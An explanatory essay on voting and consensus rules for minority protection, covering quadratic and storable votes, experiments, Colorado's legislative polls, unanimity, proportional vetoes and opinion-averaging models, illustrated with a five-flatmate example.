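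The chance *p* isn't exactly the same for everyone. Lalley and Weyl prove that this matters less as the group grows, provided that the strengths of people's preferences are independent draws from a known distribution. When the two sides are evenly balanced on average, votes are nearly proportional to strength. When one side is ahead, someone with an extreme preference on the losing side may occasionally find it worthwhile to buy enough votes to overturn the result alone. The probability that a group contains such an extremist is roughly inversely proportional to its size, so the expected loss disappears in a very large electorate, but not necessarily in a flat of five people.

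*Voting Squared* (2015) proposed quadratic voting for political decisions, as a better answer to the tyranny of the majority than supermajority rules or weighted votes. But if votes cost money, richer people can buy more of them. Casella and Macé prefer giving everyone the same budget of tokens, or "voices", to divide among several issues. Spending *y* voices on an issue gives a voter √*y* votes. A voter who thinks each vote is equally likely to matter on every issue does best by casting votes in proportion to the strength of her preference on each issue. If the full budget counts as 1, her votes on an issue equal the strength of her preference on it divided by the square root of the sum of all her squared strengths.

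### The flat with a budget of votes

At *b* = 3, the sum of Anna's squared strengths is 9 + 4 = 13. She casts 3/√13, or about 0.83 votes, for silence and 0.28 against each of the other rules. Everyone else does the same for their own cause, so each rule gets 0.83 votes in favor and 1.11 against, and none passes. At *b* = 6, each rule passes by 0.95 votes to 0.63. Quadratic voting therefore gives the same decisions as adding up strengths, without asking anyone for a score.

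This works because the five flatmates have equally large concerns overall. Finn mildly dislikes every rule and has no cause of his own, but he gets the same budget as everyone else. He casts 0.45 votes against each rule, and all five now fail at *b* = 6 by 1.08 to 0.95. An equal budget of voices in effect rescales everyone's scores to the same sum of squares, so people who care little about anything gain influence.

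With a linear budget, where votes move freely, each flatmate may well spend everything on their own rule. Every rule then gets one full budget in favour and nothing against, so all five pass, and at *b* = 3 everybody ends up with −1. Anna can't defeat Ben's rule alone, because that would take more than her entire budget. Two flatmates could together defeat Carla's rule if each kept a small part of their budget for their own rule, which nobody opposes, and spent the rest against hers.

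The single bonus vote fails in the opposite direction. If everyone adds it to their own rule, each rule loses by four votes to two, whether *b* is 3 or 6. If the bonus vote counted for more than three regular votes, all five rules would pass, again at both values of *b*. The outcome doesn't depend on *b* because a bonus vote shows which issue a member cares about most, but not how much more they care about it.

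### How small a minority can win

Suppose a group decides *k* issues, and a minority with share *s* of the members spends its whole budget on one of them. Its opponents care equally about all *k* issues and spread their budgets evenly. With a linear budget of 1 each, the minority casts *s* votes per member of the group and its opponents cast (1 − *s*)/*k*. The minority wins if

*s* > (1 − *s*)/*k*, which means *s* > 1/(*k* + 1)

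With a quadratic budget, an opponent who spends 1/*k* of it on an issue gets 1/√*k* votes there, so the minority wins if

*s* > (1 − *s*)/√*k*, which means *s* > 1/(1 + √*k*)

Casella and Macé mention the linear formula in connection with *cumulative voting*, which some companies and American local governments use to elect boards and councils. Voters can put all their votes on one candidate, so a united minority of more than 1/(*S* + 1) of the voters is sure to win one of *S* seats.

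Now suppose that every issue has its own minority of size *s*. Members of the other minorities spend nothing on this issue, so the only opposition comes from the remaining 1 − *ks* of the group. With a linear budget, all *k* minorities win if *s* > (1 − *ks*)/*k*, and with a quadratic one if *s* > (1 − *ks*)/√*k*. Rearranging gives these thresholds:

| | Linear budget | Quadratic budget |
|---|---|---|
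| One minority | 1/(*k* + 1) | 1/(1 + √*k*) |
| One minority with five issues | 16.7% | 30.9% |
| A minority on every issue | 1/(2*k*) | 1/(*k* + √*k*) |
| A minority on every issue, with five issues | 10% | 13.8% |

Once the minorities pass the thresholds in the bottom row, the group's decision is extreme on all five issues, even though at least 80% of members don't want the extreme position on each one. Each minority makes it easier for the others to win by not defending the status quo on their issues.

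For minorities to win every issue under a linear budget, they must together make up more than half of the group, however many issues there are, though each minority can be small. Under a quadratic budget, their combined share must exceed 69% with five issues and 82% with twenty. Survey evidence suggests that people who are both extreme and intense are fairly rare, so minorities seem unlikely to win every issue in a large population. Winning a single issue is much easier, especially on a long ballot. With twenty issues, one minority needs only 4.8% of the group under a linear budget or 18.3% under a quadratic one.

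These figures apply when opponents care only mildly about the issue. An opponent who spends everything on it cancels out one supporter who does the same, so a noise rule that matters as much to trumpet players as to light sleepers is hard to pass under either system.

Regular votes sharply raise the share of members a minority needs to win. If each member has one regular vote on each of five issues and one bonus vote, a minority needs 37.5% of the members when its opponents spread their bonus votes evenly. Five separate minorities can't all win, because each would need 30% of the members.

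### Tests in the laboratory and in California

In most of the experiments by Casella and colleagues, five students voted on two proposals. Three always opposed both and two always supported both. Each student had a regular vote on each proposal and two bonus votes. For each proposal, a computer assigned each student a strength between 1 and 100, which determined what the student earned by winning. Students learned their strength on the second proposal only after voting on the first.

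The minority would have lost every decision under majority voting. With storable votes, it won 22% to 26% of the time when its members shared the same priorities, and they earned 32% to 44% as much as majority members. When the computer drew each person's strength of preference separately, the minority won about 15% of the time and its members earned 16% to 20% as much as majority members.

The effect on total earnings also depended on whether group members shared priorities. On a scale from coin tossing to the best possible result, storable votes did 2 percentage points better than majority voting when they did and 10 points worse when they didn't. So the gain in fairness can come with lower total earnings in small groups whose members care about different things, which is closer to the flatmates' situation. Theory predicted a loss of 9 points, so the students' mistakes weren't the main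 reason. In an earlier experiment, reported in *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, Casella, Gelman and Palfrey also found that total gains came close to the theoretical prediction even though people didn't follow the best strategies in theory.

Jacob Goeree and Jingjing Zhang tested the version of quadratic voting that uses money. It produced larger total gains than majority voting, and 90% of the groups chose it after trying both. According to Casella and Macé, people with moderate preferences bought too many votes and people with extreme preferences bought too few, so most of the benefit went to the moderates.

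In May 2016, Casella and Sanchez tested both systems with 647 Californians recruited online. They asked about four propositions that campaigners were preparing for the state ballot, on bilingual education, immigration checks, teachers' tenure and public borrowing. Participants said how they would vote and divided 100 points among the propositions by importance. About half then received a bonus vote. The others chose to cast four votes of weight 1, three of weight 1.2, two of weight 1.5 or one of weight 2, each on a different proposition. These weights are close to what a quadratic budget of four voices would allow.

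On all four propositions, both systems gave the same result as majority voting. To see what might happen in other electorates, Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 random samples from each group of participants. The minority side won at least one proposition in 35% of the simulations with storable votes and 30% of those with quadratic voting, averaged over several assumptions about how people vote.

On a scale where coin tossing scores 0 and the best possible outcome scores 100, the group's benefit averaged 85 with storable votes and 71 with majority voting in the same sample. In the quadratic voting sample, the averages were 98 with quadratic voting and 94 with majority voting. The differences were not statistically significant. When the simulations used people's actual votes, the group's total benefit fell in 28% of the simulations where a minority won with storable votes and 36% of those where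 one won with quadratic voting.

This is modest support for both systems. The participants weren't a representative sample of Californians, and Casella and Sanchez chose propositions that were unlikely to end in a landslide, which are easier for minorities to win. Majority voting also did well on its own.

The most worrying result for single-issue groups is that 40% of participants in the quadratic test chose the single heavy vote, when only 24% should have done so given how they had divided their points. If the flatmates also concentrate their votes too much at *b* = 3, spending all their voices on their own rules, all five rules pass and everyone loses 1, as with a linear budget. Casella and Sanchez found that adding regular votes improved quadratic voting in their data because participants overused the heavy vote.

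### Colorado's legislature

Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives had to choose among more than 100 bills that would together cost over $120 million, with only about $40 million available, The Colorado Sun (2019) reported. In 2018, each Democratic member had received 15 votes to cast for 15 bills. According to Representative Chris Hansen, this produced a "big blob" of bills with similar vote totals.

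The caucus switched to quadratic voting in 2019. BloombergQuint's *A New Way of Voting That Makes Zealotry Expensive* says that 41 members each divided 100 tokens among 107 bills. A member could have spent all 100 tokens on ten votes for one bill or on one vote for each of 100 bills, and nobody put all their tokens on one bill. The poll gave leaders a clear ranking, with a bill on equal pay for women at the top.

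Party leaders still funded some low-ranked bills they thought too important to drop, such as one to overhaul sales tax collection. Two of the session's biggest proposals, on sports betting and taxpayer refunds, also got few votes. Hansen thought his colleagues had sensibly saved their tokens because those bills were going to be funded anyway. Saving tokens this way was harmless in an advisory poll, but in a binding vote, popular measures could fail because everyone expects others to support them.

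The Senate's Democrats ranked their favorite bills that year, and Senator Rachel Zenzinger thought ranking produced a similar outcome more simply. Without a comparison of the two methods on the same bills, it's hard to say whether quadratic voting led to better spending, but politicians kept using it. *Quadratic Voting in Colorado*, by RadicalxChange, the foundation that promotes the method and supplied the software, describes polls by Democrats in both chambers from 2021 to 2023 and by Senate Republicans in 2022.

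The polls were anonymous, which Hansen said helped members vote for what they really wanted. In January 2024, a Denver judge called the method a useful tool but prohibited its use without full transparency, Roberts reports in *Lawmakers’ use of anonymous ‘quadratic voting’ system violates Colorado’s open meetings law*. According to The Colorado Sun, the caucuses could continue if they made members' votes public. KUNC's *Colorado Democrats eliminate secrecy from bill ranking survey and reveal spending priorities* (2024) describes the first survey to show individual votes, held that April. Goodland's *The votes are in and here’s what Colorado lawmakers want to spend* describes this survey as a new process that replaced the quadratic one.

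### Collusion, neglected defense and split issues

Secrecy matters because quadratic voting rewards people who coordinate. Casella and Macé give the example of two voters who agree on two issues but have different favorites. Each plans to spend four voices on their favorite, which buys two votes. If each spends one voice on each issue instead, each issue still gets two votes and each voter saves two voices.

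Collusion can also overturn a good decision. At *b* = 3, quadratic voting keeps the flat free of strict rules. But if Anna and Ben agree not to oppose each other's rule, and each spends the saved voices on their own, both rules pass by about 0.88 to 0.83. Anna and Ben gain 2 each, and Carla, Dan and Ella lose 2 each. The agreement has the same effect as trading votes, which budgets were supposed to make unnecessary.

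With a secret ballot, such deals are hard to enforce. If Ben keeps his promise, Anna does better by spending just enough votes to pass her own rule and using the rest against his. If Ben expects this, he has little reason to make the deal. Publishing everyone's votes, as the Colorado ruling requires, lets the partners check on each other. A legislature may have to publish votes despite this, since voters need to know what their representatives did.

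Another objection is that a minority can win just because its opponents spent their votes on other issues. Under a linear budget, people who care mildly about an issue may spend nothing on it, which is how the flat ends up with five rules at *b* = 3. Under a quadratic rule, they can cast a vote on such issues and lose little influence on the ones they care about most. A voter with 100 tokens can cast one vote on each of 19 issues and still have 81 tokens left, enough for nine votes on a twentieth. Skipping the other 19 issues would add only one more vote.

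If the majority knows which issues the minority will concentrate its votes on, it can concentrate its own votes there too. Even if it doesn't know, it can prepare for every possibility. In the two-proposal experiment, theory predicts that a majority whose members have the same strengths of preference can win both proposals unless the minority has at least 40% of the members.

The result also depends on who defines the issues. Suppose *b* = 3 and Anna gets the chair to split her silence rule into four equal parts, covering different rooms. Each part is worth 0.75 to her and costs everyone else 0.25. She can now buy four cheap votes instead of one expensive one, and each part passes by 0.30 to 0.29, while the other four rules fail. Anna gets everything she wanted and everyone else loses 1. (With a linear budget, splitting the rule may hurt her, since she has to stretch her votes over four ballots.)

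A chair can prevent this by combining closely related proposals into a single question, though people may disagree about what counts as related. Changing the order of votes seems less dangerous. Casella and Macé report two models of storable votes in which the person who controls the order benefits but the others don't lose much.

### Guaranteeing minorities a share of decisions

Vote budgets give a minority a chance to win something, while other rules build the minority's share into how a group chooses its combination of decisions. In *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions*, Lackner, Maly and Nardi (2023) consider 100 voters and four issues, each with the options *a*, *b* and *c*. On every issue, 66 voters want *a*, 33 want *b* and one wants *c*.

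Suppose the same 66 voters support *a*, 33 support *b* and one supports *c* on each of four issues. Choosing the most popular option each time selects *a* on all four. *Proportional approval voting* counts a voter's first win as 1 point, the second as ½, the third as ⅓ and so on, and chooses the combination with the most points. Three wins for *a* and one for *b* score 66 + 33 + 22 + 33 = 154 points, while four wins for *a* score only 137.5. The *leximin rule* first makes the least satisfied voter as satisfied as possible, then the next, and so on. It gives *a* two wins and *b* and *c* one each, so the single supporter of *c* wins as many issues as the 33 supporters of *b*.

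Such rules are most useful to groups that lose repeatedly, like the 45 citizens in the storable votes example. Proportional approval voting would give them one of the three issues. But the ballots don't record which one they care about, so they might win issue 1 instead of issue 3.

These guarantees do nothing for the flatmates. With no strict rules, each already gets their way on four issues out of five, and both proportional approval voting and leximin keep that outcome no matter how much each flatmate values their own issue. Another type of guarantee is based on the value of the decisions. It gives each of *n* members at least 1/*n* of the value they would get by deciding everything alone. If winning on their own issue is worth *b* to each flatmate and winning on each of the others is worth 1, each one's guaranteed share is (*b* + 4)/5. Having no strict rules gives everyone 4, which satisfies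 the guarantee as long as *b* is at most 16.

Proportional rules are also vulnerable to *free-riding*, in which a voter pretends to oppose something that will win anyway, so that the rule counts them as a loser and gives them more weight on other issues. If all the flatmates want to repair the heating, Anna might vote against the repair to improve her chances on noise. Lackner and colleagues prove that free-riding is possible under every rule in the two broad families they study, except the one that picks the most popular option on each issue. That rule is immune because the result on one issue never affects another, which is also why it gives minorities no protection.

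Lackner and colleagues show that when a group settles issues one after another, the extra weight a voter gains by free-riding can change an early decision in a way that leaves that voter worse off later. Predicting whether free-riding will help requires knowing everyone's preferences on every issue, and is computationally hard even with that information. In their simulations, free-riding helped more often than it hurt, but the risk of harm was significant. Free-riding can also fail when several voters try it on the same issue. If three of the five flatmates free-ride on the heating vote, the heating won't be repaired.

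## Consensus rules and vetoes

A group can also protect minorities with a *unanimity rule*, under which a proposal passes only if no member opposes it. Groups that say they decide by consensus usually mean something like this. They can apply it to single rules or to whole packages, and can require everyone's consent either to forbid something or to permit it. Depending on the version, the flat ends up with anything from no rules to all five.

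If each strict rule needs unanimous agreement, none passes, because four people object to each one. This is the same result as issue-by-issue majority voting, and it doesn't depend on *b*.

If the flatmates decide on packages of rules instead, anyone whose rule is left out of a package only loses from it and will veto it. So the only package that can pass is the one with all five rules. At *b* = 6 it passes because everyone gains 2, while at *b* = 3 it fails because everyone would lose 1, and the flat stays without rules. Unanimity also blocks the three-rule package that a majority can impose.

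Now suppose that noise after eight, meat in the kitchen and so on are allowed only if all five flatmates consent. Anna vetoes noise, Ben vetoes meat, and the others use their vetoes on their own issues, so all five strict rules are in force whatever *b* is. Each flatmate does best by using the veto no matter what the others do, since it brings them *b* and doesn't affect the other four rules. At *b* = 3, each gets −1. They could avoid this loss by giving up their vetoes together, but they would have to agree on a package.

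| What needs everyone's consent | Result at *b* = 3 | Result at *b* = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting each rule | No rules, 0 each | No rules, 0 each |
| Adopting a package of rules | No rules, 0 each | All five, 2 each |
| Permitting each activity | All five, −1 each | All five, 2 each |
| Dropping all five rules at once | No rules, 0 each | All five, 2 each |

When the flatmates decide the five rules one at a time, the *default*, meaning what happens if they agree on nothing, determines whether consensus is moderate or extreme on every rule. When they decide all five together, the result depends on the intensity of their preferences and not on the default.

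Packages also allow compromise if the rules can vary in strictness. In the graded version at *w* = 3, everyone prefers any common level of strictness between 0 and about 8.6 to having no rules, so the flatmates could agree unanimously on half-strict rules.

### Where the default comes from

Groups often don't notice that they have a default until they disagree. Bruenig (2013), in *Adventures in consensus*, describes an encampment that made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree about smoking. Neither a proposal to ban it nor a proposal to allow it would get unanimous consent. The group therefore needs some theory of what is allowed when it has decided nothing, and the consensus rule can't supply one. A default that allows everything until the group forbids it would permit smoking, but it would also permit people in the camp to punch each other until the group agreed on a ban, which nobody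 thinks is acceptable.

The flat has the same difficulty. Whichever default applies, someone lives with an arrangement they never agreed to. Having no rules seems like the natural starting point because the flatmates moved in without any, but Anna could say that nobody asked her to consent to noise at eleven at night. Rae argues in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* that this can't be avoided, and that neither unanimity nor a universal right of consent is possible.

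Early reviewers of Buchanan and Tullock's book complained that its emphasis on unanimity was conservative because it would preserve the status quo. A commentary published with a later edition of *The Calculus of Consent* calls this shortsighted, since the book inspired many studies of alternatives to ordinary majority voting. That defends the book's influence well but doesn't answer the complaint about the rule. Requiring everyone's agreement does protect the status quo, and whether that is conservative depends on what the status quo is. If a shared flat already had five strict rules, for example, requiring unanimity would protect those rules.

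### Members who don't object

If the flatmates were indifferent to each other's rules, nobody would object and all five rules would pass one at a time, for a gain of *b* each. Under a unanimity rule, even mild objections can change the outcome from all five rules passing to none.

Many groups that use consensus also let a member "stand aside", which means stating a reservation without blocking the proposal. If the flatmates block only the rules they strongly oppose and stand aside on the rest, all five rules pass at *b* = 3 as well as at *b* = 6. At *b* = 3, being considerate in this way leaves each of them 1 worse off. A strong opponent, such as Ben if he practises the trumpet at night, would still block the silence rule.

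### The price of everyone's agreement

In *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock consider a person choosing a group's decision rule before knowing which side of future disputes they will be on. Any rule short of unanimity may impose decisions that harm that person. Buchanan and Tullock call this harm an external cost, and only unanimity eliminates it. If reaching agreement took no time or effort, a rational person would therefore always choose unanimity.

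A proposal that harms some people can still pass unanimously if the winners compensate the losers. At *b* = 6, Anna gains 6 from silence and the other four lose 1 each. She could do some of each person's washing-up, worth slightly more than 1 to them, and still gain almost 2. Her rule would then pass by itself. At *b* = 3, she would have to give up more than 4 to gain 3, so she wouldn't try. With compensation, requiring unanimity on each rule separately gives the same decisions as adding up strengths of preference.

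The same reasoning applies in reverse. *The Structure of the Models*, another chapter by Buchanan and Tullock, describes a group in which any one person can order collective action. Suppose 49 people want a measure and 51 oppose it, and each would give up their preference for $100. The 51 opponents can afford to pay the others to drop the measure. In the flat at *b* = 3, if Anna could insist on silence, the other four could each offer her 0.9 to put up with noise. She would get 3.6 instead of 3, and each of them would avoid a loss of 1. So where people can easily pay each other, the default has more effect on who pays than on which rules the flat ends up with. Payment won't work for people who treat their cause as sacred, and some of them become angrier when offered compensation.

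Reaching agreement also takes time and effort. In *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock explain that people who all benefit from a deal still have to divide the gain, so each has a reason to seem less interested than they are. At *b* = 6, the five rules together bring the flat a total gain of 10. Anna can refuse her consent unless the others take over her chores. Each of them would still benefit if the extra chores reduced their gain by less than 2, so she could hold out for nearly the whole 10. The others can do the same, and the flat may spend months arguing about a package that everyone prefers to the status quo.

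Holding out is much less effective when a decision requires slightly less than unanimous agreement. Buchanan and Tullock give the example of towns where the owners of 20% of nearby properties could block an exception to the zoning rules. Getting 80% to agree is much easier than getting 100%, because an owner who holds out can't be sure that enough others will do the same.

If four of the five flatmates were enough to decide at *b* = 6, the others could ignore Anna's demands and adopt only their own four rules. They would prefer this, since each would get 3 instead of 2. But Anna would lose 4, and the others would have a reason to exclude her even if she had asked for nothing. Relaxing unanimity therefore reduces the burden of bargaining but brings back some of the harm to people who are left out. Buchanan and Tullock recommend the rule that minimizes the expected total of the two, and that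 rule can differ from one kind of decision to another.

They also note that bargaining takes more time and effort in larger groups and in groups whose members differ more. Single-issue members with strong opponents have the most to fear from a majority, so they have good reason to want a veto, but they will also find agreement the hardest to reach.

### When nobody can afford a deadlock

Sometimes everyone would rather accept an option they don't favor than reach no decision. *Group decision-making in the shadow of disagreement* (Eliaz, Ray and Razin, 2007) gives the example of a university department that will lose a post if it can't agree on whom to hire. Professors who care little about the choice tend to go along with others, while those who care a lot argue for their candidate.

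In one model, a group chooses between two options. Each member either announces a favorite or declares neutrality, and neutral members count as supporters of both. An option is eligible if it has at least the required number of supporters. If only one option is eligible, it wins, and if both are, the group tosses a coin. If neither is, the group is deadlocked, which every member considers the worst outcome.

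Speaking up can turn a coin toss into a win, but it can also turn a loss into a deadlock. Suppose a member values her favorite at *v* and the other option at *v*′, compared with a deadlock. The win is worth (*v* − *v*′)/2 to her and the deadlock costs her *v*′. She therefore speaks up if

(*v* − *v*′)/(2*v*′) ≥ (chance of causing a deadlock)/(chance of turning a coin toss into a win)

Suppose the landlord will fine each person 2 if the flat can't agree on whether to have quiet evenings. The left-hand side is then 1.5 for Anna at *b* = 6 and 0.5 for each of the others. Anna will risk a deadlock that is up to one and a half times as likely as a win, while the others will risk one that is at most half as likely. At *b* = 3, Anna's figure falls to 0.75. The threat of a deadlock therefore makes people act on how strongly they feel, even though nobody asks them to put a number on it.

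Eliaz and colleagues assume that strong feelings are equally common on both sides, so their results concern how a minority can win without caring more on average, not whether the more intense side always wins. They look for stable outcomes, in which nobody would gain by behaving differently. There is always one in which the majority speaks up more readily than the minority, which adds to its advantage in numbers. In a large enough group, there is also one in which the minority speaks up more readily, as long as the group doesn't require unanimity and the minority's expected share is larger than the share needed to block a decision. The minority then wins more often than the majority.

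The group doesn't have to be very large for the other kind of outcome to appear. In one calculation, the minority was expected to make up 40% of the group and a decision required three-quarters support. The outcome that favors the majority was the only one in a group of four, but the other kind appeared at twelve members.

Raising the required level of agreement makes it easier for the minority to block the majority's option, but also easier for the majority to block the minority's, so it doesn't necessarily help the minority. In an example with 1,000 people and a 40% minority, an outcome favoring the minority exists if blocking a decision requires more than 300 people, but not if any group of more than 10 can block it. Under unanimity, such outcomes may not exist at any group size, depending on how strengths of preference are distributed.

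A chair who favors one side can also end up helping the other. If the chair nearly always picks the favored side's option when both are eligible, that side's supporters can declare neutrality, while their opponents have to speak up to have any chance of winning. When the two sides are equally large on average, the side the chair opposes wins more than half the time.

All this depends on people preferring the other side's option to a deadlock. Eliaz and colleagues believe their results would still hold if a small proportion of members lacked this preference, because those members would always announce their favorite. But in the ordinary flat, a deadlock leaves things as they are, which is what four of the five people want on every issue. They have no reason to stay neutral, so Anna's rule fails. She benefits from consensus only if a deadlock brings a penalty like the landlord's fine. If every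 issue came with such a fine and the mild objectors kept giving way, the flat could end up with five strict rules that nobody would have chosen as a package at *b* = 3.

### The most intolerant minority

In his 2016 essay *The Most Intolerant Wins*, the writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb went further, arguing that when 3% or 4% of a population refuses to compromise, everyone else may end up following the minority's preferences. For example, many soft drinks sold in the United States are kosher, although very few Americans keep kosher. Those who do will drink only kosher lemonade, and other people don't mind drinking it, so it is simpler for a manufacturer to make one kind for everybody.

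Taleb describes how such a preference can spread. If one member of a family eats only certain food, the family may start cooking it for everyone. When the family goes to a barbecue, the host may serve it to all the guests. Suppose 4% of people insist on this food and are scattered at random among families of four. About 15% of families then include at least one such person. If four families meet at each barbecue, 48% of barbecues include at least one, as do 93% of groups of four barbecues.

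This works only if the minority is spread out. If its members all lived in the same families and went to the same barbecues, the figure would stay at 4% at every level, and shops could serve them separately. Taleb recognizes this condition and adds that compliance must cost little. Kosher lemonade costs about the same to make and tastes the same. Vegetarians make up more than 4% of the population in many countries, but most restaurants still serve meat because their other customers would miss it and adding a vegetarian dish is easy.

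Intolerant minorities can also get in each other's way, which Taleb's examples don't show. A light sleeper and a trumpet player can't both have their way in the same building at the same hour. Even compatible demands can together leave everyone worse off. Suppose each flatmate threatens to move out unless the flat adopts their rule. Losing a flatmate would cost each of the others 2 in extra rent, while accepting the rule would make them only 1 worse off, so they give in. If they do this five times, each time considering only the latest threat, they all end up with −1 when *b* = 3.

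Taleb mostly discusses cases where the minority won, so his essay doesn't show how often minorities win. His argument is most plausible for decisions that somebody has to make once for everyone, such as what to serve at a party, and much less so for formal votes, where mild opponents can easily say no.

### Vetoes in proportion to numbers

When every member has a veto, one person has as much blocking power as forty. In 1981 Hervé Moulin proposed a *proportional veto* instead. Under this rule, a group containing a quarter of the voters can block about a quarter of the options, starting with those its members like least.

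Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, adapt this idea to the question of which options a society should permit, such as which medical treatments doctors may use or which answers an AI system may give. Each voter ranks the options and says which ones are acceptable. The result is a list of permitted options, which can include all of them or none, and somebody chooses among them later. They propose three reasons for leaving an option off the list:

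- too few people accept it (*sufficient support*);
- it comes at the disproportionate expense of a minority (*minority protection*);
- a clearly better option is available, for example one that everyone accepts when this one is unacceptable to some.

A simple approval threshold deals with the first reason. But it does not distinguish opponents who barely mind an option and agree on little else from a united minority that ranks it near the bottom.

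Dong and colleagues protect minorities with a version of Moulin's veto in which people can't help block an option they accept. A group of *s* of the *n* voters can block an option if they all find it unacceptable and all prefer more than a fraction 1 − *s*/*n* of the options to it. With 100 voters and ten options, 25 people can block the two options they all rank at the bottom if they find both unacceptable. They can't block their third-worst option, because they prefer only seven options to it and would need eight.

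Their preferred method makes it easier to block options with little support by replacing *n* in the formula with *a*, the number of people who accept the option. If the other 75 voters all accept an option, the 25 opponents now need to prefer more than two-thirds of the options to it, so they can block their three worst. If only 50 voters accept it, the opponents can block it even if it is their fourth-worst. If an option's opponents outnumber its supporters, they can block it without agreeing on a better one, so every permitted option has the support of at least half the voters.

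The table shows the share of the options that a united group can block when everyone else accepts them:

| Size of the group | Proportional veto | Support-weighted veto | Proportional veto, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 11% | 20% |
| 25% | 25% | 33% | 50% |
| 40% | 40% | 67% | 80% |

Doubling everyone's veto power would also guarantee that every permitted option has majority support, but it would give very small groups twice their proportional share. Oddly, a blocked option could also become permitted when more people who reject it join the vote, a problem that the support-weighted veto avoids.

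The flat can choose among 32 packages of rules. Suppose each flatmate accepts any package that is at least as good for them as having no rules, and *b* = 6. Under the plain proportional veto, anyone left out of a package of three or four rules can block it alone. But this veto permits packages of one or two rules, including the silence rule alone, which four of the five flatmates find unacceptable. The support-weighted veto blocks these smaller packages and permits only two outcomes, no rules and all five. It doesn't choose between them, although everyone prefers all five. At *b* = 3, it permits only the package with no rules. In this example, it therefore allows the same outcomes as unanimity on packages, without giving every member an absolute veto.

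Dong and colleagues tested the methods on five sets of data. CoVal, published by OpenAI, contains people's rankings of four AI responses to ethical questions, and people could mark responses as unacceptable. The political data come from surveys about real elections. The kidney data use 301 people's views on who should get a transplant, and the Moral Machine data treat 137 countries as voters on how self-driving cars should behave. The last set consists of computer-generated elections. The table shows how many cases in each set exposed the weakness of a method that follows only one of the three principles:

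| Data | Cases | Proportional veto permitted an option that most people rejected | Majority threshold permitted an option that a proportional veto would block |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoVal | 319 | 52 | 50 |
| Computer-generated | 600 | 347 | 115 |
| Political | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Kidney | 60 | 60 | 37 |
| Moral Machine | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The support-weighted veto never permitted an option that most people rejected or one that a proportional veto would block. A method based on average strength of preference permitted options that most people rejected in 41 of the 60 kidney cases, and options that a proportional veto would block in 27.

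The support-weighted veto doesn't enforce the third principle by itself. In 175 of the CoVal cases, at least one response was acceptable to everybody, and in 132 of these the method also permitted a response that somebody had rejected. Dong and colleagues therefore add a final step based on majority comparisons between options, which removes such responses whenever a unanimously accepted one exists. The combined method is much more selective, and in the kidney cases it permitted barely more than one of the 100 options on average.

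The CoVal results are the most informative, because participants said which responses were unacceptable. In the kidney and Moral Machine data, the researchers generated the options at random and inferred what each voter would accept, so the counts partly reflect those methods. The researchers also left out CoVal questions for which nobody had rejected any response, so the CoVal figures overstate how often the methods of choosing a response would differ in general.

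Dong and colleagues also assume that everyone is honest, but people can have reason to lie to gain blocking power. At *b* = 3, Anna could block the outcome with no rules under the support-weighted veto by claiming that it is unacceptable and the worst of all 32 outcomes. Since the method would still block every other outcome, it would permit none, and the flat would again need a default.

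## How discussion moves a group's position

Vetoes, vote budgets and majority votes all start from what members already want, but if the flatmates talk first, they may want something different by the time they decide. Anna might win the others over to quiet evenings, or they might talk her out of them. The outcome depends largely on how firmly each person holds their view, and there are simple models for working it out.

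### Averaging each other's opinions

In the best-known model, which the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, everyone states a position and then moves to a weighted average of all the positions, including their own. Each person's weights add up to 1 and represent how much each member sways that person. The group repeats this averaging until nobody moves.

On the noise scale, Anna starts at 10 and the other four start at 0. Suppose the others weigh all five members' views equally, at 0.2 each, while Anna gives her own view a weight of *a* and splits the rest equally among the others. If *a* = 0.8, Anna is at 8 and the others are at 2 after one round. After two rounds, they are at 6.8 and 3.2, and eventually they all converge on 5.

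For other values of *a*, the meeting point depends on Anna's share of the influence, *s*. To find a member's share, take the weight that each person gives them, multiply it by that person's own share, and add up the results. Anna gives herself *a*. The other four, who have the remaining 1 − *s* between them, each give her 0.2. So

*s* = *as* + 0.2(1 − *s*), which means *s* = 0.2/(1.2 − *a*)

and the group settles at 10*s*. If every flatmate is this stubborn about their own issue and weighs everyone equally on the rest, all five scales settle at the same level. The table also shows the loss to each member, judged by what they wanted before the discussion. With no rules, that loss is 300 at *w* = 3 and 600 at *w* = 6.

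| Weight on own view, *a* | All five scales settle at | Loss, *w* = 3 | Loss, *w* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 208 | 400 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 175 | 250 |
| 0.95 | 8 | 268 | 280 |
| 1 | 10 | 400 | 400 |

When each member is immovable on a different issue, the group reaches a consensus that is extreme on every issue. At *w* = 3, everybody is then worse off than with no rules, at least by their original wishes. That loss is real if the others only got tired of arguing, but if Anna persuaded them that noise after eight is worse than they thought, their original wishes are out of date and the new rule may suit them.

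Some stubbornness helps all the flatmates, who do better at 5 than at 2 for both values of *w*. But each of them gains from becoming even more stubborn, whatever the others do. They can end up in the same trap as when each can veto an activity, even though no one has a formal veto.

The model also limits how far and how fast an extreme member can move the group. As *Unique Nash equilibrium of a nonlinear model of opinion dynamics on networks* (2023) explains, a consensus reached this way is a weighted average of the starting positions, so it can never be more extreme than the most extreme member. Reaching it can also take a long time. With Anna immovable, the others are only at 4.9 after three rounds. In a group of 100 whose other members weigh everyone equally, moving them halfway would take 69 rounds. If Anna's weight on her own view were 0.95 instead of 1, that larger group would settle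 at about 1.7, while the flat would settle at 8. So in a large group, a single member has to be almost completely immovable to have much effect.

A second immovable member can prevent consensus. According to *Recent advances in opinion propagation dynamics* (2020), members who average in this way are sure to reach a consensus only if, after some number of rounds, at least one person's starting view has influenced everyone. Anna's view meets this condition when she is the only immovable member. But if Ben practises the trumpet at night and won't move from 0, he and Anna never influence each other. The other three end up at 5, and the group never agrees.

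### Members who keep returning to where they started

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen developed a version of the model in which people never quite let go of their starting positions. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026), which combines models of discussion with voting, describes these members as defending their positions while they discuss. Each has a stubbornness *θ* between 0 and 1:

next position = *θ* × starting position + (1 − *θ*) × weighted average of current positions

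At *θ* = 0 this is DeGroot's model, and at *θ* = 1 the member never changes position. Researchers have traditionally set *θ* equal to the weight a person puts on their own view, but *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) treats the two separately. A person can trust her own judgment without being tied to her initial position.

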